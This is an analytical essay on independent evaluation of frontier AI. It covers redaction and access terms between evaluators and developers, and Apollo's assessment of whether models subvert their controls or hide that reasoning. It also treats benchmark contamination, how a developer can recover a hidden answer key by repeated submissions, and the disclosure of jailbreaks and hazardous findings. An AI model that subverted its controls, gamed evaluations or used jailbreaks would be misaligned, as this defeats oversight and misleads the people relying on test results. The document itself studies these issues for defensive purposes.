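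Readers therefore know that an estimate exists, and that an outside organisation has seen it and still agrees that the risk is low. That's much better than an unexplained gap, but they have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. METR had also asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions on an "assurance checklist", and it could publish the questions but not Anthropic's responses.

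An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR explains that Anthropic's published report addressed many of the earlier issues, so the lower count may mostly reflect a better report. Outsiders can't compare the versions, but METR deserves credit for disclosing the earlier count, which it could easily have left out.

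This kind of review has become fairly regular. METR's *Updates* page lists a March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a May review of one section of the company's February risk report. Reviews of two sections of the August report followed in October and November.

### AEF-1 and the redaction statement

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has tried to turn some of these practices into a standard called AEF-1, which covers independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. METR staff contributed to the standard. SecureBio, a Forum member that helped develop it, has published how it applies the rules.

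SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing of its public reports. It discloses its funding, never accepts money that depends on its results, and states in the report if it thinks its access was insufficient. Developers see the report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". If SecureBio removes anything, it says whether the removals materially affect its conclusions.

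That last disclosure, a redaction statement, places almost no burden on the developer and gives readers information that only the evaluator can have. Suppose a report concludes that a model's safeguards are adequate but has two paragraphs missing. If the evaluator states that the removals don't affect the conclusion, readers at least know that someone who has read those paragraphs still holds it. If the evaluator states that they do, readers know the published argument is incomplete.

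The statement still depends on what the evaluator considers material, and METR's Frontier Risk Report showed that a report can lose supporting details without any change to the statement. It also covers only information that the evaluator saw, so a report could truthfully carry a clean redaction statement even though the developer had withheld the most worrying evidence. Evaluators also need to describe the limits on their access, which is presumably why SecureBio promises to do both.

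### The dispute of September and October 2026

These questions became urgent in September 2026, when the heads of AI companies began to promise embedded evaluation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would provide embedded evaluators too. Days after the essay, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

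OpenAI said that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, that assessors should control their findings, and that companies should be able to protect sensitive information. Nearly everyone could accept this, but the assessors' independence would depend on who decided what was sensitive.

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who signed in a personal capacity. The letter sets out five conditions. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other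 or with the company. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. They should be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. They should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, with exceptions for customer data and other sensitive third-party data.

Although the letter calls for "full editorial control", its signatories accept redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. They want a time limit on the redaction process so that a company can't delay a report indefinitely, and they want evaluators to be able to speak directly to company boards. The evaluators and the companies therefore agreed that some trade secrets should stay out of public reports, but disagreed about how broad the protected categories should be and who should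 make the final decision.

Apollo Research published its own proposal, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, on 30 September 2026. The proposal suggests that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo was excited about the companies' promises but warned that embedded evaluation might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little effect on decisions.

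In the week of 12 October, Reuters reported that the private negotiations looked rather different from the public promises. Two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications on 5 October. One person said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Both companies partly disputed this. Anthropic said the description was not accurate for all of its discussions, so it may have been accurate for some. The company said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential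 information and let evaluators disclose whether there had been major redactions.

Reuters' account of the talks relies on unnamed sources, so it is hard to know how far either company went. But Anthropic's own reply confirms that it wanted an approval right over some evaluators, a few weeks after its chief executive wrote that evaluators should publish without editorial control.

METR made its own proposal on 14 October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR also wanted evaluators studying unreleased models to ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee working on similar questions, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

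### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its three-tier system the next day, and OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. The table compares the arrangements with named evaluators. "General practice" refers to OpenAI's October statement that it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve full reports.

| Evaluator and developer | Scope and length | Limits on access | Publication |
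|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (tier 1) | One chapter of the August risk report | Narrow investigation, with less information than in higher tiers | Anthropic has an approval right |
| METR at Anthropic (tier 3) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No approval right; narrow redactions, which METR can contest in public |
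| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about models subverting control; four months | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff | No redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect of removals; special rule for what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | That run only; a second assessment awaits agreement | General practice |
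| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Approved models, documents and researchers | General practice; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals to monitor and debug training | "Deep access", without much public detail | Goodfire will publish some findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

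Anthropic's middle tier, which the table leaves out, gives evaluators more information than tier 1 and lets them publish without approval. The company can require redactions, but evaluators can challenge them publicly. Tier 3 has similar publication rights and differs from the middle tier mainly in access.

A redaction statement is more useful if the evaluator can also contest the redactions. Reuters reports that METR can publicly question Anthropic's redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the missing information. If Anthropic removed a fact about its training methods, for example, METR could write that the removal concerned training, that it affected a conclusion, and that METR considered it unjustified. The fact would stay secret, but misusing the right to redact would hurt Anthropic's reputation.

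The categories that Anthropic can redact are also fairly narrow. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. It doesn't mention details of training and compute, which caused difficulty in METR's 2025 review, but its list may not be complete.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The comparison to bank inspectors makes METR's position look stronger than it is, because inspectors have legal powers and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

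SecureBio's position is more awkward. It says that in every model assessment it follows its principles, which give developers no power to remove unfavourable findings. Yet in tier 1, Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes. Perhaps SecureBio doesn't regard a review of a chapter as a model assessment. It had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review.

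### Apollo's terms and the attestation rule

Apollo's is the most detailed of OpenAI's four agreements. Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether strong testing can bring out this behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo can consult relevant code, training data, logs and intermediate versions of models.

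On his AI blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's summary of the publication terms. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This goes a little further than an ordinary redaction statement, because a removal may leave a conclusion unchanged but give readers no way to check it.

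Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI provides a company attestation or Apollo can establish the finding independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. If Apollo found logs showing the outage, it could report it, subject to the usual redactions. Without logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the outage. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers that it had declined and how this limited the conclusions.

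The rule has some merit, because employees can be wrong about systems they don't run, and a formal statement from the company is better evidence than a casual remark. A company also takes a bigger risk by attesting to something false than by having an engineer who misremembers. But employees' accounts are most valuable when the official account is wrong or incomplete, which is also when OpenAI has the most reason to decline to attest. A request for attestation may also reveal who spoke to Apollo. If OpenAI declined, readers would know that something was missing, but probably not whether it was a two-week outage or a trivial misunderstanding.

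OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Critics worry about this especially because OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sharing information with outsiders.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Mowshowitz thinks the partners are credible and the agreements are worth having, but he thinks they plainly fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. The pilots are short, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He likens Goodfire's part to contract work for OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, calls METR's scope extremely narrow but also considers the four projects reasonable collaborations. The dismissed researchers see the announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them,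 Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and recalls asking colleagues why these conversations were happening at all.

Mother Jones objects to OpenAI's influence over who takes part. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team and the staff they can interview. It can also offer each organisation different terms, and it can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that outsiders find their blind spots through such conversations.

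OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it says assessors will get some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code, model checkpoints and monitoring systems. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson said that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI says it developed its protocols with input from the assessors. It also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement AI executives signed in September that called for independent evaluation but didn't specify how to do it.

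The critics are right about access. Even by OpenAI's own description, assessors get only some of the access its researchers have, for a limited time and for agreed questions, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than what METR had proposed. The case against OpenAI on publication is weaker, with the attestation rule as the main exception. Apollo's terms are closer to what the evaluators asked for in their letter than to a right of approval over publication, and they are better for readers than the tier 1 terms SecureBio has with Anthropic.

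Editorial independence matters less, though, when the developer has chosen the questions. Apollo can publish an unfavourable answer about whether models tried to subvert their controls, but the agreement doesn't help it report on a model or period outside the agreed scope. Some of these limits may ease in early 2027, when OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

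## Keeping the test questions secret

Those agreements cover developers' secrets. Evaluators also keep their test content secret, mainly to prevent contamination, which is the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data.

### How test items reach the training data

Publication is the most obvious way for test questions to leak. Developers train models on much of the public internet, so an evaluator who posts a test online should expect it to end up in training data, even if no developer intends this. People also copy questions into papers, forum posts and code repositories, and those copies stay online even if the evaluator takes the original down.

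Some questions were public before anyone turned them into a test. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI created in 2024, consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. But the programmers who first fixed each issue published their solution, which anyone can download.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tested whether models had memorized the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task never mentioned, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task and 15 turns to probe three other models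 for memorized content. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview all reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the task, in at least some cases. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID number.

A test can also leak without anyone publishing it, because the evaluator's prompts pass through the developer's servers. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) contrasts this with a human exam, where a student leaves remembering only a few questions. A developer can log all of them and use them to train its next model. Unless the two sides use a double-blind arrangement, in which neither sees the other's material, the evaluator has to trust the developer's promise not to keep the prompts.

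Sometimes the answer to a secret question is already public. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved an unpublished research-level maths problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

### How much contamination raises scores

Truong and colleagues cite an example from 2023, in which GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older problems from the programming competition site Codeforces and none of 10 recent ones. Twenty problems is a small sample, but researchers have since measured the effect more carefully.

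Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed data from small Llama 2 models that earlier researchers had deliberately trained on test items. The data covered four well-known tests of reasoning, maths and general knowledge. Xiao and Cheng compared scores on each item's original wording with scores on a paraphrase that required the same skill. Models trained on the test items scored about 19 percentage points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrase, after subtracting the gap for a clean model. Models trained only on the legitimate practice material showed no such advantage.

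Paraphrases can leak too, though. When the researchers trained models on the paraphrased test, comparing scores on the paraphrases and the original wording did not reveal the contamination at all. Comparing the paraphrases with freshly written items did, because the models scored about 33 points higher on the paraphrases. To check reliably for contamination, an evaluator therefore needs new questions rather than reworded ones.

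The 19 points come from models deliberately trained on the test, so contamination probably adds less to a typical commercial model's score. Xiao and Cheng also looked at 47 publicly released models and found that switching to paraphrased questions hardly changed their ranking, with no model moving more than three places. Most of these models seem to have had similar exposure to the tests, which raises all their scores. However, a developer that trains on a test when its rivals don't can rise a lot in the ranking. On the maths test GSM8K, two of the deliberately contaminated models fell 10 and 17 places when paraphrases replaced the original questions.

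The 47 models are old by 2026 standards, but there is some evidence about newer ones. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could guess hidden parts of test items. All three succeeded much more often on existing tests than on newly generated problems. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that models also tend to be more accurate on multiple-choice questions that can be found through a web search. That could partly be because questions about familiar subjects are easier both to find and to answer.

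In a safety evaluation, the order of the models matters less than whether a score crosses a threshold, so contamination is a problem even if it raises every model's score by the same amount. Contamination of a test of weapons knowledge makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which might delay a release for no good reason. Contamination seems clearly worse in a test of refusals, because it makes a model look safer than it is.

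### Comparing public and held-out items

The usual check is to keep a holdout set, which neither developers nor the public can see, and compare the scores. Suppose a model answers 82% of 500 public items correctly but only 74% of 200 held-out items. The gap is 8 percentage points. Its standard error (roughly, how much the gap would vary by chance with other samples of similar items) is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 500 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 200) ≈ 0.035

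or about 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the gap, so it runs from about 1 point to about 15.

Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the real gap could be trivial or very large. About three quarters of the variance comes from the held-out set, because it is smaller. If the evaluator doubled that set to 400 items and the scores stayed the same, the interval would run from about 2.5 to 13.5 points. Doubling the public set would narrow the interval much less.

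Even a precisely measured gap wouldn't prove contamination, since the held-out items may be harder. In Xiao and Cheng's data, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrased version of one test, HellaSwag, because the rewriting had made it harder. An evaluator can check for this by giving both sets to an older model that can't have seen the public items. If that model also does about 8 points worse on the held-out set, difficulty is the likely explanation. An even better approach is to write all 700 items together and choose at random which 200 to hold back.

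Equal scores wouldn't prove that the results are valid either. The held-out questions might have leaked too, or they might be easier, which would offset the effect of contamination. A developer could also train on thousands of questions in the same style, which would raise both scores without much improving the ability the test is supposed to measure.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a real example. OpenAI funded it and has most of the solutions, but Epoch holds some back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro's results on both parts. In the three easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53. This 10-point gap is only weak evidence that access helped, because the same calculation as before gives an interval from about −5 to 25 points.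 In the hardest tier the gap was reversed, and the model solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 it didn't.

Epoch AI considered neither difference statistically significant. The simple formula would make the reversed gap just significant, but it is unreliable for such small sets. An exact test gives a probability of about 7% that a split at least this uneven would arise by chance. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, had also done relatively well on the held-out problems in this tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that they made up five of the eight problems it solved. It's quite possible that the 20 held-out problems are just easier.

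### How a hidden set wears out

A hidden test set gradually loses its value even if nobody publishes it, because the developer learns something about the questions from every score the evaluator returns.

In an extreme case, a developer has all 200 questions of a multiple-choice test in its logs and can submit answers as often as it likes. It changes one answer at a time and resubmits. If the score goes from 148 correct answers to 149, the new answer is right. After several hundred submissions, the developer has the whole answer key, even though the evaluator reported only total scores.

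Ordinary, honest development can have a similar effect. A developer might submit 20 versions of a model, keep the changes that came with higher scores and build the next version on them. Some of those changes will have improved the model, but others will just have happened to suit these 200 questions. The more often the developer repeats this, the less reliably the score predicts how the model would do on other questions. Publishing only the best of the 20 scores would distort the evidence further. Truong and colleagues add that several developers could pool their results to work out what a fixed test contains.

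Evaluators have several ways to slow this down:

- Few submissions: each developer gets only a small number of scored attempts. Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions, gives entrants public feedback as they work but bases the final ranking on a hidden set.
- Coarse feedback: if the evaluator rounds scores to the nearest 5 points, a change in one answer out of 200 will usually be invisible.
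- Replacement: the evaluator retires old items and writes or generates new ones. This takes a lot of expert time, and the new items need to be about as hard as the old ones if scores are to stay comparable.
- Canary strings: the evaluator puts a unique piece of random text in every test file. Developers can search their training data for the text and remove any file that contains it, and a model that can reproduce the text has probably trained on the file. But this relies on developers doing the filtering, and it misses copies from which someone has dropped the string.

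SecureBio combines two of these methods, canary strings and coarse feedback, with a holdout set that it doesn't share with any outside organisation. It regularly runs models on that set to look for mismatches with their other scores, and checks whether tasks have leaked publicly. It doesn't give developers the solutions or scoring information for its other private tasks. It reports only overall statistics, so that developers can't identify particular tasks and optimise for them, and it doesn't allow them to train on any part of its tests.

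These precautions are sensible but imperfect. When SecureBio runs the holdout set on an unreleased model, the questions presumably have to pass through the developer's servers. And a developer that honestly wants to fix a weakness learns less from overall statistics than from a list of failures.

### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues think a test can be both private and public. They would keep its content private to prevent gaming, and publish its design. If the design were also secret, outsiders couldn't notice, for instance, that a test called "general intelligence" consisted mostly of programming questions.

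They support the case for private content with economic models in which an evaluator sets the rules and a developer then decides where to put its effort. In one model, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, the evaluator hides how much each part of the test counts. Suppose a government grades AI models on honesty and on resistance to misuse. A developer that knows honesty makes up 80% of the grade will mostly work on honesty. If the government announces that one of the two will count for 80%, but that it will choose which at random, the developer has to work on both. This can work better than the best transparent scheme if the developer dislikes risk and knows more than the government about which part it can improve more easily. In another model, by Braverman and Garg, some randomness in the score itself is useful, and an evaluator could add it by drawing on a changing pool of hidden questions.

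Truong and colleagues also report results that count against secrecy. Ghalme and colleagues calculated a "price of opacity" and showed that secrecy can make an assessment less accurate, particularly when the assessor doesn't know what the people under assessment believe about the rules. A developer that guesses wrongly about a hidden safety test might put its effort into the wrong safeguards. More generally, secrecy helps in these models when developers respond to a known test by gaming it. If developers can do better on a test of safeguards only by building better safeguards, publishing the test is beneficial. These models are analogies rather than evidence about how AI companies behave, and I expect the balance between secrecy and publication to differ from test to test.

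The proposal is less clear about scoring rules. Truong and colleagues would hide a test's content, in which they include the rules for marking answers and combining them into a total, but they also say a transparent design should reveal scoring criteria. Publishing the rules is usually better, as METR's two very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

The face recognition tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, are fairly close to the proposal. NIST runs every vendor's algorithm on the same secret data and often keeps the data secret afterwards. It publishes its protocols, error measures and detailed results, including differences in accuracy between demographic groups. But NIST has two advantages that most AI evaluators lack. It has no commercial stake in the outcome, and vendors submit their algorithms to it, so it doesn't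 have to send them the test data.

The SAT, a test for admission to American universities, also combines secret questions with a public design. The College Board, which runs it, publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' university grades. Similar studies would be hard to do for many AI safety tests. The College Board can compare scores with the grades that thousands of students get every year, but validating a bioweapons test this way would mean waiting to see which models contribute to an attack.

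Scale AI's SEAL leaderboard ranks models on unpublished questions written by experts, and excludes models that may already have been exposed to the prompts through an API. Scale describes its general methods, but Truong and colleagues rate the openness of the leaderboard's design as only low to moderate. Scale also sells training data to the companies whose models it ranks, so those models might do well because their training data resembles the test, even if nobody at Scale intends it.

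Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, simulated a milder version of this problem, in which the evaluator leaks nothing, but the same annotators both write training data and judge the results. They used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to play the annotators of two companies, and fine-tuned one copy of a Mistral model on each company's answers. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers won 51% of comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but 39% when Claude was. Human annotators may favor their own style less than language models do, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Publishing the test's design wouldn't remove this bias, and readers would also need to know about the evaluator's customers.

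### FrontierMath's funding and errors

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and owns them. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked for it before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but did not make clear until later that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

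Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and nothing here shows that it trained on them. But when OpenAI announced o3's record score, Epoch had not yet finished the holdout set that could have provided an independent check.

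The holdout set for the easier tiers also has a weakness. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own and see the questions, and that Epoch would withhold only the solutions. A company with OpenAI's resources could presumably pay mathematicians to solve 50 problems. Most other developers have seen only the 12 public samples, so even an honest comparison between companies involves unequal access to the questions.

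The errors took longer to come to light. Epoch AI had reviewed a random sample of problems a second time and found that about 1 in 20 needed correction. In a later analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be conservative. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

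Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12. Together these make up 42% of the set, about four times the supposedly conservative assumption. Scores rose after the update, although the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch's posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The faulty problems had made models look less able than they were. In a test of dangerous capabilities, that kind of error could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

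Epoch could test any model and publish the score, but it couldn't share OpenAI's test problems with anyone else without written permission. Other researchers couldn't rerun the test or look through the answer key, so finding the errors was left almost entirely to Epoch and OpenAI.

### Errors in public tests

Public tests have had serious errors too, so publication would not necessarily have prevented this. Before releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each candidate problem. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model often failed them, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole test. Many of these tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example for not using a function name that the task never mentioned.

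OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audited 100 randomly chosen tasks from it. Often the tests barely checked whether the model had completed the task. In one case the tests came from a buggy version of the software, so a correct solution would fail.

Months later, OpenAI reached a similar view in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If every broken task had rejected correct work, they could not have scored much above 70%, so they must have passed some broken tasks through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models,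 had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The comparison favours public tests, but by less than one might expect. An outsider with no special access found serious faults in SWE-Bench Pro within a day of OpenAI's endorsement, which nobody could have done with FrontierMath. But SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months before OpenAI's audit, about as long as FrontierMath went uncorrected. Errors may also go unfixed after someone finds them. One commenter on the LessWrong post had audited all of SWE-Bench Pro, reported the faults to its maintainers and received no reply.

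Evaluators with secret tests can get some of the same benefit by paying independent experts to check the items in confidence and by publishing retired items. AI-assisted review should also make errors easier to find, as it did for FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

Another option is to ask questions that nobody can answer yet. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces a public test of 68 maths problems with no known solution as of August 2026. A model whose training data ends before then can't have memorised an answer. As people or models solve the problems, Epoch can leave out those whose solutions appeared before a model's training cutoff and compare models on the rest. The test will shrink over time, but nobody has to keep it secret. This won't work for a test of weapons knowledge, where experts already know the answers and the questions may be dangerous to publish.

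## Withholding findings that could cause harm

An evaluator that measures how much a model could help with weapons or hacking may end up with a file of dangerous questions and correct answers, and perhaps a reliable way past the model's safeguards. Publishing this material can be dangerous, which is a reason for secrecy separate from protecting trade secrets or keeping test scores valid.

### What an attacker would learn

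The harm from publishing a finding depends on how much it adds to what an attacker already knows or could easily find out. From most to least helpful to an attacker, the main kinds of finding are roughly:

1. A working method. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. Publishing one that works on a model people can use today gives every reader the model's help, including readers who could never have found the technique themselves.
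2. Dangerous questions with their answers. Much of the information may already be scattered across the scientific literature, but the test collects it in one place, and experts have checked it.
3. A weakness that the developer hasn't repaired, described without the method. If a report states that one model's biology filter is unreliable, attackers know which model to try, but they still have to find a way in.
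4. The bare fact that a model can do something. Anyone with access to the model could probably discover this by asking it.

Publishing a jailbreak that every developer has blocked gives attackers very little. However, the Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 *Issue Brief* on biology evaluations warns that even a high-level finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat. The Forum also worries about "attention hazards", where a report alerts people to a kind of misuse they hadn't considered.

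It is hard to know how much publishing a jailbreak helps attackers in practice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. It found them just by combining simple public techniques. If jailbreaks are that easy to find, publishing one more won't help a skilled attacker much, though it could still help an unskilled one.

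*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which help from mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' overall performance on virology laboratory work. However, so many participants failed, with or without a model, that the trial could have missed a real effect, and there were signs of improvement on some subtasks. Models have also become more capable since. The trial is a reason to doubt that every leaked dangerous answer would lead to disaster, but a weak reason to publish such answers.

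### Between silence and full publication

Evaluators have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and they can combine them.

| Option | What the public gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Summary score | The result, ideally with its margin of error | Outsiders can't check the test |
| Description of the test without its items | Enough to judge roughly what the score means | Faulty questions stay hidden |
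| Restricted annex | The main report, and the knowledge that an annex exists | The public depends on whoever can read the annex |
| Sharing with governments or vetted researchers | Possibly nothing directly | Each new recipient could leak the material |
| Delayed release | The finding, but later | It may come too late to affect a decision |

Guidance from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, makes transparency the default. But it recommends sharing a jailbreak method only with trusted parties, such as the developer or a government institute, and withholding from the public every feature of the metrics, protocol and test set that could help an attacker. It also advises evaluators to consider what people could infer from the shared parts. For example, a transcript with the prompt removed might still reveal the technique if the model's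 reply repeats some of the prompt.

For a biology evaluation, the Frontier Model Forum would publish the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations. It would share fully specified threat models and detailed methods only with trusted networks. It would limit details of specific vulnerabilities to those who need to act on them until the developer has fixed the problem or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed. Many of the Forum's experts wanted evaluators to publish their elicitation methods, meaning how they had enhanced a model's performance, but there was no consensus. The Forum's brief therefore suggests giving a rough measure of effort, such as the number of hours spent.

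The Forum also lets the amount of disclosure depend on the result. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts think that when researchers claim a model lacks a dangerous ability, they should publish more detail than usual so that outsiders can check the claim. Both rules are reasonable ways to limit hazards, but together they mean the public gets less information about the models that are more worrying.

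### SecureBio's rule for what counts as hazardous

To decide which material is hazardous, SecureBio checks whether it falls in the refusal set of a benchmark called BioTIER, consults representatives of academia, civil society and governments, or does both.

SecureBio's own researchers built BioTIER to test whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt needed consensus approval after three rounds of review. Marshall and colleagues sort them into three sets:

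- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers a very narrow range of the highest-risk topics, such as how to obtain dangerous pathogens. Models should refuse these for general users.
- Biomedical DURC, or dual-use research of concern (149 prompts), covers knowledge that scientists need but others could misuse. Models should answer these only for verified researchers.
- Related Biology (144 prompts) covers harmless biology, as well as general or commonly known information about risky subjects. Models should never refuse these.

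The refusal set consists of Catastrophe Avoidance and Biomedical DURC. The main advantage of the rule is that SecureBio has a written standard before it sees a result, so it can't easily stretch the definition of a hazard to suit a developer. Outsiders can also use the Related Biology set to challenge a decision to withhold findings, because an evaluator can hardly call commonly known information about a risky topic too dangerous for a report if models should give it out freely.

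But Marshall and colleagues designed BioTIER to judge how models respond, and reports contain material it doesn't cover, such as a jailbreak technique unrelated to biology. Whether to withhold that material depends on the consultation, and SecureBio's published principles don't name the people it consults or explain what happens if they disagree.

### How coordinated disclosure works for software

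Software security has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw in an email program that lets anyone read other people's messages. The researcher reports it privately to the company, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it. The company confirms the flaw and starts on a fix while the researcher keeps the details confidential, usually for 90 days. Once users can install the fix, the researcher publishes the details, and other companies can check their own products for the same mistake.

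If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can take over. CERT/CC, part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988. It receives the report, coordinates repairs with the affected companies and then publishes an advisory. The time limit on withholding the flaw is essential because a company that ignores the report can expect the researcher to publish anyway.

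### Where models differ from software

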